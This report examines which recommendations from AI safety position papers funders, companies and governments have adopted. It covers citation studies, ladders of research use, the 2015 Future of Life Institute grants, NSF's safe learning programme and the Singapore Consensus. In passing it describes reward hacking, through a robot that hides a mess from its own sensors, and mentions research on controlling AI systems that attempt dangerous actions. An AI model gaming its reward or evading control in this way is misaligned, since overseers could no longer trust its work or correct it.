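# Which recommendations in AI safety position papers have been adopted, and by whom

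## What counts as a recommendation, and what counts as adopting it

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. Many papers in the field report experiments or new methods. In others, researchers recommend action, for example that companies let outsiders test their models, that funders pay for neglected work, or that governments pass a law. Some of these recommendations are now company policies, conference rules or statutes, while others never received a response.

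Words like "impact" and "influence" can mean that an official read a paper, that a company promised what the researchers wanted, that the company kept its promise, or that it would have acted differently without the paper. Each of these needs its own term.

### Papers, requests and the organisations that receive them

A position paper is a paper whose main purpose is to argue that someone should do something, not to report a new result. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main venues, opened a separate track for such papers in 2024 (Wagstaff, 2023, *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*). Reviewers judge whether a position is worth considering, whether or not they agree with it. ICML's 2026 review criteria also include a "Call to Action", which means that readers should finish the paper knowing who has to take which steps. NeurIPS, the other large machine-learning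 conference with such a track, defines position papers in almost the same words and rejects literature reviews, but its 2026 criteria don't include a call to action, so a researcher can publish a position there without asking anyone in particular to do anything.

ICML's criterion is the useful one for tracing adoption. In this report, a recommendation is a request in a position paper with a stated or clearly implied actor and action. "AI should benefit everyone" has neither. *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) is more typical. It argues that regulators' plans depend on technical tools that do not yet exist, and that machine-learning researchers should build them, so both the actor and the action are clear. It also recommends closer collaboration between technical researchers and policymakers, but nobody could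 say when a government had adopted that recommendation, because any new meeting makes collaboration a little closer. Its related request for more technical expertise inside governing institutions is easier to check, since one can count staff.

Much writing on AI policy contains no recommendations. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts the field into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies options and work that prescribes. A forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, or a list of ministries that could regulate chips, may change how people think, but neither contains anything to adopt. Expert reports and open letters often have the same purpose as position papers, so this report groups them together. It labels them separately because a government has a different relationship to a report it commissioned than to an article it didn't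 request.

An adopter is the company, funder, conference, standards body, legislature or agency that acts on a recommendation. A company can change how it trains and releases its own models, but not anyone else's. Funders can influence researchers by choosing which work to pay for, and conferences can do so by refusing papers that lack a required statement. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, write technical rules that are voluntary until a law or a contract refers to them. A legislature can bind everyone in its territory, and an agency can issue rules, run tests or enforce the law within its powers. The adopter need not be the organisation the recommendation was addressed to. If companies ignore a recommendation and a legislature then makes it law, the legislature is the adopter.

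### How far adoption has gone, and whether it lasts

A company that runs a chatbot usually gives it standing instructions that users do not see, and can change them overnight. Suppose a position paper recommends that every such company keep a public log of these changes. That recommendation could pass through all five levels of uptake.

| Level of uptake | What the organisation has done | In the invented case |
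|---|---|---|
| Mention | It refers to the paper or the proposal without taking a side | A parliamentary committee lists the paper in a footnote to its report on chatbots |
| Endorsement | It states that the proposal is right | A company's chief executive tells a newspaper that public logs are a good idea |
| Formal commitment | It promises the action in writing | The company publishes a policy that promises a log from 1 January |
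| Regular practice | It carries out the action repeatedly, and outsiders can see that it does | Two years later the log has a dated entry for every known change |
| Legal duty | It makes the action compulsory by law or binding rule | A state legislature requires logs and sets a fine for missing entries |

The committee's footnote is a policy citation, meaning a reference to a scholarly work in a document written by or for policymakers. It commits the committee to nothing, and the chief executive's remark commits the company to little. The important step is from endorsement to formal commitment, because outsiders can then compare the organisation's conduct with its own text.

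Scholars of research use have built similar ladders. In *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001) used six rungs, adapted from an earlier scale by Knott and Wildavsky: transmission, cognition, reference, effort, influence and application. They asked social scientists at Canadian universities how often their research from the past five years had reached each rung, and counted "sometimes" as reaching it. Of 1,229 respondents, 630 reached reference, meaning that practitioners had cited their work, and 412 of those reached application. About a third of those who reached reference therefore fell short of application, even by their own account, which may well be generous.

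The five levels in the table depend on what the adopter wrote or did, not on what the researcher believes. They also differ from the Canadian ladder in that an organisation can enter at any level, whereas Landry and colleagues treat each rung as building on the one below. A legislature may require logs from companies that never endorsed them, and a company may keep a log for years without committing to do so. A legal duty doesn't prove regular practice either, because a statute may pass before its duties begin, or firms may ignore it. The levels are ordered from less to more binding, which need not be the order in which they occur.

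Adopters also change what they adopt. The company might log only the changes it considers significant, which is still a formal commitment but a weaker one than the researchers wanted. Rogers (1983), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, a textbook on how new practices spread, calls such alterations "re-invention" and admits that scholars overlooked them for decades because they assumed an innovation stayed the same as it spread. An altered version can suit the adopter's circumstances better than the original, or it can leave out the part the adopter would have found burdensome. Comparing the adopted text with the original request clause by clause is necessary to tell which has happened.

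Retention, as distinct from the level of uptake, describes whether an adopted recommendation is still in force, weakened or withdrawn at a later date. Rogers calls withdrawal "discontinuance" and cites a survey of Wisconsin farmers in which about as many gave up an innovation in any given year as adopted it for the first time. A count of new adopters alone would have shown steady progress. Rogers separates giving up a practice for a better one from giving it up out of disappointment, and the same distinction applies to AI policy. The researchers lose nothing if the chatbot company replaces its handwritten log with an automatic public feed, but they lose what they recommended if it deletes the log after an embarrassing entry, even though it did make the original promise.

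### Whether the paper had a part in it

A log may be created and stay in use even if the two researchers had nothing to do with it. Attribution is the strength of the evidence that the paper contributed to the adoption, and it has three grades.

Attribution is documented when the adopter's own document names the paper, or when the researchers who wrote the paper took part in the decision. For example, the legislature's explanatory notes might cite the paper as the source of a clause, or one of the researchers might have joined the company and drafted its policy. Attribution is probable when the adopted text closely matches the request, the timing is right, and the adopter is known to have had contact with the researchers. This would be the case if the company's policy appeared five months after the paper, under the same headings, and the researchers had briefed the team that wrote it. Attribution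 is parallel when the adopted measure matches the request but no link has been shown, so the paper may or may not have had an effect. A rival company that starts a log in the same year may have read the paper, or may have been responding to customer complaints.

Even documented attribution does not prove that the paper changed the outcome. The United Kingdom's national assessment of university research, REF 2029 (2026), applies a stricter test. Research underpins an impact only if it made a "distinct and material contribution", without which the impact would not have happened or would have been significantly smaller. Applying that test requires knowing what the adopter would have done without the paper. A footnote in a statute's explanatory notes cannot show this, because someone else might have put the same idea to the same committee a month later.

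One difficulty is that ideas are usually older than the papers that recommend them. The political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how issues reach the US federal government's agenda, described policy ideas as drifting in a "policy primeval soup". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) describe how proposals circulate and soften there, slowly compared with how fast a problem can reach the top of the agenda. A paper may therefore write down what officials and researchers had been telling each other for years, and its publication date is a poor guide to the age of the idea. Kingdon also thought it futile to search for an idea's origin because every source has an earlier one, which SuperSummary's *Plot Summary* of his book calls an infinite regress. That goes too far for the present purpose, since one can ask whether a particular paper helped a proposal along without asking who thought of it first.

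Papers also overlap in what they recommend. If five groups of researchers ask for outside testing of AI models and a company then introduces it, the company's policy will match all five papers, which is only weak evidence that any one of them influenced it. *The influence of public policy and administration expertise on policy* (Haunschild, Williams and Bornmann, 2025) adds that policy shifts typically have several causes, and that think tanks and other intermediaries stand between the researchers and the decision. A shared peculiar detail, such as an unusual number or a list in the same odd order, is better evidence than broad agreement because it is hard to explain by coincidence.

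Both researchers and adopters can have reasons to misreport influence. Engagement and impact make up 25 percent of a university unit's result under REF 2029, which gives departments good reason to look for impact. Bann, Courtin and colleagues (2024), in *Dialling back 'impact' claims*, argue that career structures and the competition for funding and publication push researchers to draw policy implications even from single studies. In interviews at two research-intensive institutions, one British and one Australian, academics described exaggeration as almost unavoidable where impact was not obvious, according to The Conversation's *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research*. They were talking about predictions in grant applications, so the interviews are evidence of pressure to exaggerate, not evidence that academics misreport past influence. Still, an author's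 own statement is not enough to count an attribution as documented. A company that adopts a recommendation may like to present the policy as its own invention, or may cite a respected academic to make a commercial decision look principled.

That last possibility is one that Carol Weiss's work helps to describe. Weiss, a Harvard professor, evaluated a programme of the US government's "War on Poverty" in the 1960s, delivered three volumes and heard nothing back, a story retold by Dale (2003), in *In Conversation*. Much of Weiss's later work dealt with what governments do with research. Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, set out seven ways of thinking about it. Later scholars mostly work with three, which Haunschild and colleagues credit to a 1980 work by Weiss:

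- Instrumental use: research leads directly to a decision, as when the legislature reads the paper on chatbot logs and writes its request into a bill.
- Conceptual use: research changes how people see a problem, as when officials who had thought of a chatbot as a finished product begin to think of it as a service that can change every week.
- Symbolic use: research lends support to a position that someone already holds, as when the company decides on a log for marketing reasons and cites the paper in the press release.

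Asked in 2003 how often research causes a particular law to pass, Weiss told Dale that this was "not very common" and that research more often discredits old myths and offers new perspectives. Weiss's 1979 paper, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, offers an explanation. According to AcaWiki's summary, a study can settle a decision only if clear findings reach the responsible people while they are considering the issue and do not run against strong political interests. Officials report a smaller gap between direct and indirect use. In a 2004 survey of government staff by Amara, Ouimet and Landry, which Haunschild and colleagues report, 40.4 percent called university research at least moderately important for instrumental purposes, 59.5 percent for conceptual ones and 51.8 percent for symbolic ones. These figures rely on recollection, and people may not remember, or admit, using a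 study symbolically.

The grades of attribution capture instrumental use best. Symbolic use can be misclassified as instrumental, because a press release that names the paper counts as documented attribution whatever the company's reasons were. The grades miss most conceptual use, because an official who has come to see chatbots differently rarely leaves a document that explains why. A record built on these grades will therefore understate the slow kind of influence that Weiss considered usual.

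### Which cases, and what their selection hides

The cases run from 2015 to December 2026. In each, researchers, experts or signatories published a text asking an identifiable actor to take an identifiable action, and there is a public record of the response, such as a grant programme, a set of submission rules, a company policy, a statute, a veto or an open refusal. These are the best-documented cases, so they are not a random sample.

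Adopted recommendations are easier to find than rejected ones. In the chapter *Contributions and Criticisms of Diffusion Research*, Rogers explains that a practice which spreads leaves a record to study, while one that fails leaves few visible traces, so scholars know far more about adoption than about rejection. The same is true of advice on AI. A law has a number and a date, but a refusal leaves a trace only if the request was prominent enough for somebody to refuse it in public, and a paper that no company or ministry ever opened leaves none. Dividing the number of adopted recommendations by the number of cases found would therefore give a meaningless success rate. Rogers suggests studying failures alongside successes from the same setting. The ten mechanisms proposed in a single 2020 report allow something close to this, because all ten can be followed whether or not they were adopted.

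Rogers also complained that scholars in the field assumed adoption was the right choice and rejection a mistake. The book's example comes from Rogers's own research. In 1954 Rogers interviewed 148 farmers in an Iowa community about new agricultural chemicals. One had refused them all because they killed the earthworms and songbirds in his fields, and he was rated as traditional on Rogers's scale. The US Environmental Protection Agency banned the insecticide DDT in 1972, and bans on several of the chemicals in the Iowa study followed. By 1983 Rogers was calling the farmer a "superinnovator".

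## How often research is cited in policy, and how often it is acted on

A mention is the lowest of the five levels of uptake and the easiest to count, because software can search millions of documents for references. Finding out whether anyone acted on a paper takes far more work, since someone has to ask each organisation what it did.

### How software finds a policy citation

Most recent counts rely on Overton, a commercial database launched in 2019 that collects white papers, draft bills, parliamentary transcripts, think-tank briefs and clinical guidelines. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) counted 17.5 million documents in Overton as of June 2025. Governments had published 85.7 percent of them, two thirds were in English, and 40 percent came from the United States. By 2026 the total had passed 21 million, according to *Characterising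 the policy landscape* (Adie, Hart and Shamash, 2026).

Policy documents often lack a bibliography, and one document may use several reference styles, so Overton's software looks for references anywhere in the text. According to Overton's *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?*, the software splits the text into paragraphs and scores each one for signs of a reference, such as author names or a journal title. If the score is high enough, it extracts the title, source and year and searches Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. It accepts a result only if the Crossref record closely resembles the paragraph. Overton would rather miss a reference than record a false one. It aims for at least 98 percent of matches to be correct and for the software to find at least 80 percent of scholarly references. The software usually finds more than 95 percent of the journal articles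 cited in English-language documents.

Those figures don't apply to papers that Crossref has no record of, which the software can match only if Overton has indexed them separately as policy documents. Euan Adie, Overton's founder, said in an interview for Crossref's *Drawing on the Research Nexus with Policy documents* (2024) that preprints, papers posted before peer review, had been harder to find than expected. That matters more for AI than for most subjects. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments about AI that companies, universities and others had sent to US agencies, and found that 41.9 percent of the citations to research articles were to preprints. AI companies also publish some research only on their own websites. Counts based on Overton therefore probably understate how often policy documents cite AI research, though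 nobody has measured by how much.

### The base rates

Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, compared Overton's records with 18.3 million publications from 2010 to 2019 and found that policy documents had cited 3.9 percent of them at least once. The share was 6.5 percent for publications from 2010 and 0.8 percent for those from 2019, which had had only months to be cited when the researchers collected their data in June 2020. By field, it was 12.3 percent in the social sciences and humanities and 0.9 percent in mathematics and computer science. For papers in conference proceedings, where much machine-learning research appears, the researchers' counts work out at 0.4 percent. A position paper on regulation at a machine-learning conference is hard to place in these figures because it has the format of computer science but the subject matter of social science.

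Other counts are of the same order of magnitude. Overton's *Three things we've learned about policy citations* cites a study that found that policy documents had cited 5.8 percent of articles published between 2008 and 2016, ranging from 47 percent in development studies to 0.1 percent in drama and theatre. Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* that intergovernmental organisations alone, such as the World Bank and the World Health Organization, have cited 0.71 percent of papers published since 2015.

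Asatani's team also found that a researcher's past policy citations predict new ones. A paper's chance of being cited rose above 10 percent if one of its authors already had eight or more papers that these organisations had cited. To see whether such researchers simply chose more relevant subjects, the team paired each of 2,450 climate-modelling papers by the most-cited group with a paper by someone else on nearly the same topic. Policy documents had cited 50.1 percent of the most-cited group's papers and 28.1 percent of the others. The team suspects that close relationships with the organisations explain the gap, and over a third of the most-cited group had written for the UN's climate panel. In AI and data science, policy citations are less concentrated among a few people.

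Overton detects no references in most government documents, but nearly half of the documents with a detected reference cite research. Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger (2026), in *Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources*, analysed over 1.2 million documents from 2000 to 2024 that had at least one detected reference. Of these, 52 percent cited only policy sources, such as other government reports, 24 percent cited only scholarly works, and 24 percent cited both. In the full database, Murat and colleagues found scholarly references in 4.7 percent of government documents and references to other policy documents in 7.4 percent, so about 88 percent or more had neither. Some of these will contain references that the software missed, especially in Japanese and Chinese.

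Governments also get research second-hand. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) examined the policy documents that US government bodies cited between 1998 and 2021. About 49,000 of these documents contained no scientific references, and most of those came from other government bodies. About 32,000 contained at least one scientific reference. Think tanks were the most common source of this second group, and the pattern was especially strong in Congress. Congressional committees tended to cite left-leaning think tanks under Democratic control and right-leaning ones under Republican control.

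A single policy citation is hard to interpret. If a think tank cites a paper, Overton records a policy citation even if no official ever reads the think tank's report. If a congressional committee does rely on the report, the paper may have reached the people who write laws, but the committee's document will name only the think tank.

### Cited but not followed, followed but not cited

Some citations only supply background, and others are symbolic in Weiss's sense, defending a decision the department has already made. In *Does citation matter?*, Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues (2018) studied where and how research appeared in childhood obesity policies from New South Wales, Australia, between 2000 and 2015. According to the summary in *Quantifying the Relevance of Youth Research Cited in the US Policy Documents* (2025), the policies mostly used the cited research to validate their claims.

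Officials may cite advice in order to reject it. US agencies usually have to invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before making it final. Tran and colleagues report a study by the political scientist Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that a record of considering each objection helps an agency defend its rule in court. The study covers public comments, not academic papers, but an agency could have the same reason to cite a paper it disagrees with.

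The opposite case, adoption without citation, is harder to detect. Statutes have no reference lists, so a legislature can copy a definition or threshold from a paper without naming it, and the only trace may be in a committee report or the drafter's memory. Murat and colleagues compared six broad topics in Overton and found that documents about law were the least likely to cite research. They point out that officials may consult evidence without citing it in the final text. Overton itself calls citations a narrow measure and warns that a policy document may cite a news story or blog post about research instead of the research itself.

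Overton does not track AI companies or academic conferences, two of the main groups that AI safety researchers address. If a paper leads a company to rewrite its safety policy or a conference to change its submission rules, the paper gains no policy citation unless a government, think tank or similar body later writes about the change.

### What cities did with their own experiments

The best direct measurement of adoption comes from US local government. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, 2024) followed up 73 randomised controlled trials that 67 departments in 30 cities ran between 2015 and 2019. In these trials, chance decided who got the new treatment, so a difference in results is unlikely to have another cause. The cities ran them with the Behavioral Insights Team, an organisation that tests "nudges", small changes meant to influence what people do. The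 nudge was usually a new or reworded letter or email, and the trial measured whether more people then responded as the city had hoped.

In 2021 the researchers followed up with every department and counted a nudge as adopted if the department had since used at least one of the tested versions in its own communications. Conditions were unusually favourable because the changes were cheap, the evidence came from the city's own residents, and the departments had helped to design the trials. Even so, the departments adopted the nudge in only 20 of the 73 cases, or 27 percent.

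| Type of trial | Trials | Adopted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *By result* | | | |
| No effect or a negative one | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| Positive but not statistically significant | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| Positive and statistically significant | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| *By type of communication* | | | |
| A new communication | 52 | 6 | 12% |
| A change to an existing one | 21 | 14 | 67% |

Cities were barely more likely to adopt a nudge that had worked than one that had not. They left 23 successful nudges unused and kept four that had had no effect or had made matters worse. The size of the effect made no detectable difference to adoption either. The groups are small, and the figures are still consistent with a real advantage of 20 percentage points for successful nudges, so evidence may have influenced adoption, but good results were clearly not enough to ensure it. The researchers estimate that the adopted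 nudges delivered about a third of the benefit cities would have gained by adopting every effective one.

Whether the letter already existed mattered much more. If a department sends the same reminder every year, the improved wording can replace the old one, whereas somebody has to decide to send a new letter again. DellaVigna's team call this organisational inertia. The cost of printing and posting new letters could also have explained the gap, but in an earlier version of the study DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2022) found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost almost nothing to send. Trials were not randomly assigned to use new or existing letters, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, although the result held up in a series of checks.

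Characteristics of the city explained less about adoption. Neither population nor a certificate for good use of data predicted it. Cities that still employed the official who had worked on the trial adopted 33 percent of the nudges, compared with 19 percent in other cities, but there were so few trials that the difference could be due to chance.

The researchers asked 118 experts, both academics and practitioners, to predict the results. The experts were about right on the overall rate but wrong about the reasons. They expected the trial's result to matter a lot, and their average forecasts for the three groups of results ranged from 11 to 47 percent, while the actual rates were between 25 and 30 percent. They also expected only a modest difference between new communications, at 30 percent, and existing ones, at 41 percent.

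All these departments already knew the results of their trials. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested an earlier step, whether telling politicians about research changes what they do, in an experiment with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one part of the study, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, valued studies with larger samples more, and changed their beliefs when they saw the findings. In another part, the researchers told a randomly chosen group of mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, which raised the probability that a municipality would adopt such letters by 10 percentage points.

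Because mayors were randomly chosen to receive the information, this is much stronger evidence of influence than any citation count. But the effect is modest, even for a simple policy that raises money. AI safety recommendations would often impose new costs or limits on a government or company, and there is seldom a trial showing that the measure works. Neither experiment gives a rate that applies to such recommendations.

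### What is known about AI research

*How does scientific research influence policymaking?* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected nearly 10,000 AI policy documents and more than 1.6 million links between them and research articles. It concluded that much of research's influence on policy is indirect, with intergovernmental organisations as important intermediaries. *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development* (Cabral and Salles-Filho, 2024) found that the research cited in AI policy documents came mostly from high-impact journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Both studies cover AI research in general. No published study appears to have counted how often policy documents cite AI safety papers.

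*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted how often other researchers cite AI safety work. It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six US universities published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. It divided credit for joint papers among the institutions involved. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the universities, although the companies, apart from Google DeepMind, did not publish more of this research than the universities did. Across all generative AI research, company papers averaged 78 citations each and university papers 22.

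These figures measure only academic attention. A researcher who builds on a company's training method will cite the paper that introduced it, whether or not a government or another company has followed the paper's recommendations. Most of the companies' lead came from papers on how to train models to behave as intended and how to test them, and many of these papers make no policy recommendations. A single paper can also change the totals substantially. One OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations seems to be missing from the data, which record 17,709 citations for all of OpenAI's generative AI research.

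## Research agendas and the funders who took them up, 2015 to 2026

Funding for safety research is one of the milder things to request in a position paper. Nobody has to give anything up, and the researchers who might receive the money have good reason to support the request. Adoption is also easy to check by comparing the paper's topics with the eligible topics listed in funders' published calls for proposals.

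### The 2015 letter and its grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit now best known for its 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. An open letter followed, calling for research on how to make AI "robust and beneficial". More than 8,000 people eventually signed it. An accompanying document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, listed research topics in economics, law, ethics and computer science.

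Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million soon after the conference, and the institute invited researchers to apply for about $6 million of it, with first proposals due on 1 March. In *An International Request for Proposals*, a page of answers for applicants, the institute said the programme was aimed at the letter's goals and at the kind of research in the priorities document.

The two texts match closely. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) repeats a passage from the document's introduction almost word for word and uses the same four headings for computer science:

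- Verification: proving that a system has certain formal properties.
- Validity: making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does not still behave in unwanted ways.
- Security: preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control: keeping people able to steer the system once it is running.

The institute expected to spend about half the money on computer science, 20 percent on policy, 15 percent on law, ethics and economics, and 15 percent on education. The document was a list of research topics, none of which obviously covered education and outreach.

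Almost 300 teams applied for the Future of Life Institute's 2015 AI safety grants. On 1 July, *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced 37 winners, who were to share about $7 million over three years. The institute's later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million.

The institute organised the conference, published the letter and ran the grants, so its own adoption of the recommendations is weak evidence that the letter persuaded anyone. Funding from Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, is better evidence. It added $1,186,000 after its staff and a technical adviser, Dario Amodei, read the first-round applications and concluded that $6 million would leave promising projects without money. Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that the programme would have funded the extra projects without this money, but fairly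 likely that some of the winners could have found money elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy also had criticisms. Reviewers had steered finalists towards budgets below $100,000, which made a long application hardly worth the effort, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. This may partly explain why few winners worked on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that underlies today's AI systems.

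### Two lists of problems and a federal programme

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues asked researchers to work on five problems in machine learning, which they illustrated with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer (negative side effects), or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees it (reward hacking). It cannot ask its owner about every object it finds, so it has to learn from limited feedback (scalable oversight). It should try out new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), and notice when habits learned in an office are dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

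Five years later, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues grouped a longer list of problems under four headings in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). Both papers mainly address researchers, so a grant programme that follows either one adopts its recommendations indirectly.

The clearest candidate for a funder's adoption of a safety research agenda is a programme at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds much of American academic computer science. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute told applicants that a good fit for its grants would generally not be a good fit for NSF funding. By February 2023 NSF was inviting proposals for its own safety programme. According to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), it planned to spend $20 million over two years, in grants of up to $1.5 million, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation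 that provides most of Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the programme, a quarter of the planned total. ExecutiveGov reported that NSF later announced awards totalling $10.9 million to 11 projects.

Neither the introduction to NSF's call nor its programme description names either paper, but the call overlaps substantially with *Unsolved Problems*.

| Heading in *Unsolved Problems* | Treatment in NSF's call |
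|---|---|
| Robustness: withstanding rare events and deliberate attacks | Includes extreme events but excludes defence against adversaries |
| Monitoring: detecting anomalies and hidden behaviour | Includes both, as well as methods for inspecting a model's internal logic |
| Alignment: getting models to pursue the intended objectives | Lists "competently achieving unintended objectives" as one kind of silent failure |
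| Systemic safety: reducing risks in a model's surroundings, for example through better cyber defence | Does not appear in the programme description |

The wording of NSF's call is better evidence of influence than the broad overlap in topics, which could be a coincidence because many researchers cared about robustness. The call begins by observing that AI systems are growing quickly, that they "acquire new capabilities", and that people are using them "in high-stakes settings". The abstract of *Unsolved Problems* opens with the same three observations, in the same order and nearly the same words. Hendrycks also had links to both funders, having held graduate fellowships from NSF and Open Philanthropy as a doctoral student, so the call probably drew on the paper. Other parts of the call have different roots. Applicants had to state precisely what safety meant for their system, list their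 assumptions about its environment and supply rigorous evidence that the system was safe. These requirements are closer to the engineering of aircraft and robots than to either paper.

The influence of *Concrete Problems* on funders is harder to trace. NSF's call includes "safe generalization in unseen domains", which is close to the paper's fifth problem, but *Unsolved Problems* also covers that subject, and John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both papers. When the Future of Life Institute opened a second round of grants in 2018, it explained the aim by quoting principles from another of its conferences, held at Asilomar, California, in 2017. *Concrete Problems* may well have shaped researchers' proposals, but a call for proposals would not show that.

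### Governments write their own lists

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, started a larger programme, the Alignment Project, which funds research on alignment, or getting AI systems to act as people intend. It began with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The other backers include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, several philanthropic funds, and public bodies in Canada and Australia. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The project can also provide computing power, which a 2020 report had asked governments to give academics.

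The UK AI Security Institute wrote its own research agenda rather than adopting an outside paper. It organised the agenda by academic discipline around two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. *Our priority research areas* also refers applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit research group. The institute thereby endorsed those lists as sources of ideas, though applicants were free to ignore them.

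It is doubtful that the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* will continue. In February 2026 the government promised a second round for that summer, but by August the institute was telling visitors to the project's website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. The institute still expected to offer other academic grants.

Singapore's government convened a conference in April 2025 to get experts from competing countries and companies to agree on one list of research priorities. The conference produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, by officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), described it as the shared priorities of over 100 experts from 11 countries. The first version divided the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release.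 A second conference in May 2026 led to an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev as lead writers. The update added a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing for the failures and misuse that prevention misses.

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 version, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and officials from the EU's AI Office and the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes. All of them took part as individuals, so their participation does not commit their employers to the priorities. Russell and Tegmark sat on the steering committee. The glossary explains verification and validation with the questions "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?", which also appeared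 in the 2015 grant call. Software engineers had used those questions long before 2015, so the overlap shows little more than a shared vocabulary.

Casper, Mindermann and the other contributors hope that the Consensus will "inform research funding", but there is no documented case of a public funder using it to choose projects. Even in Singapore the evidence is thin:

- AI Singapore's *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* (2025) has a theme called "Control of Agents", with alignment and safety as a sub-theme. AI Singapore, the national research programme, announced it on 15 April 2025, before the first conference met.
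- In January 2026 the government announced over S$1 billion for AI research, with "responsible AI" among the priorities. MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, does not mention the Consensus. The Civil Service College's *Powering Up AI Research in Singapore* traces that priority to a National Research Foundation report from 2021–2022.
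- Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, did bring up the Consensus in the speech that announced the money, according to *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week*. That is only a mention.

### When the funder came first

In most of these cases the funder was involved before the agenda existed, although the publication dates suggest that researchers wrote an agenda and a funder then took it up. The Future of Life Institute and the Singaporean government each convened the experts whose advice they then promoted. NSF and Open Philanthropy had supported Hendrycks before *Unsolved Problems* appeared. Amodei was advising Open Philanthropy on grants a year before publishing *Concrete Problems*. Anthropic, which Amodei later co-founded, helps to pay for the Alignment Project, whose advisory board includes Redwood Research's chief executive and a Google DeepMind scientist.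 All three organisations whose lists the UK institute recommends therefore have some connection to the project.

Some people also held more than one of these roles. Dewey co-wrote the 2015 priorities, helped to run the grants based on them and then became programme officer for AI risk at Open Philanthropy. Russell, also a co-author, led one of the winning projects. None of this shows favouritism. Outside experts reviewed the 2015 proposals, and with so few specialists in the field, a funder could hardly have found competent people with no connection to the agenda. Funding a fellowship is also very different from commissioning a paper, and Hendrycks might have written the same paper without the fellowship.

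Still, the overlap weakens the case that the papers caused the spending. A funder already worried about AI risk may support a researcher who shares that worry and later pay for the work the researcher recommends, in which case the funder's interest helped produce the paper. Showing that an agenda persuaded a funder would require a case where a funder with no earlier connection changed its topics after reading one. NSF comes closest, but a quarter of the planned budget for its AI safety program came from a grant-maker that had been funding AI safety since 2015. On this evidence, agendas help funders who are already interested in AI safety decide what to pay for, but there is little sign that they persuade other funders to start.

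### A third of the budget

In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. This is much more demanding than a request to add a safety programme, which a funder can do without changing its other work. To reach a third, most would have to cut other AI research or greatly expand safety work.

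No major company or public funder appears to have adopted the figure. Although seven of the fourteen members of the Singapore steering committee had co-written the *Science* paper, as had Mindermann, the executive summary of the 2026 Consensus sets no target. It calls for investment in safety research to keep pace with AI capabilities, as does IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026).

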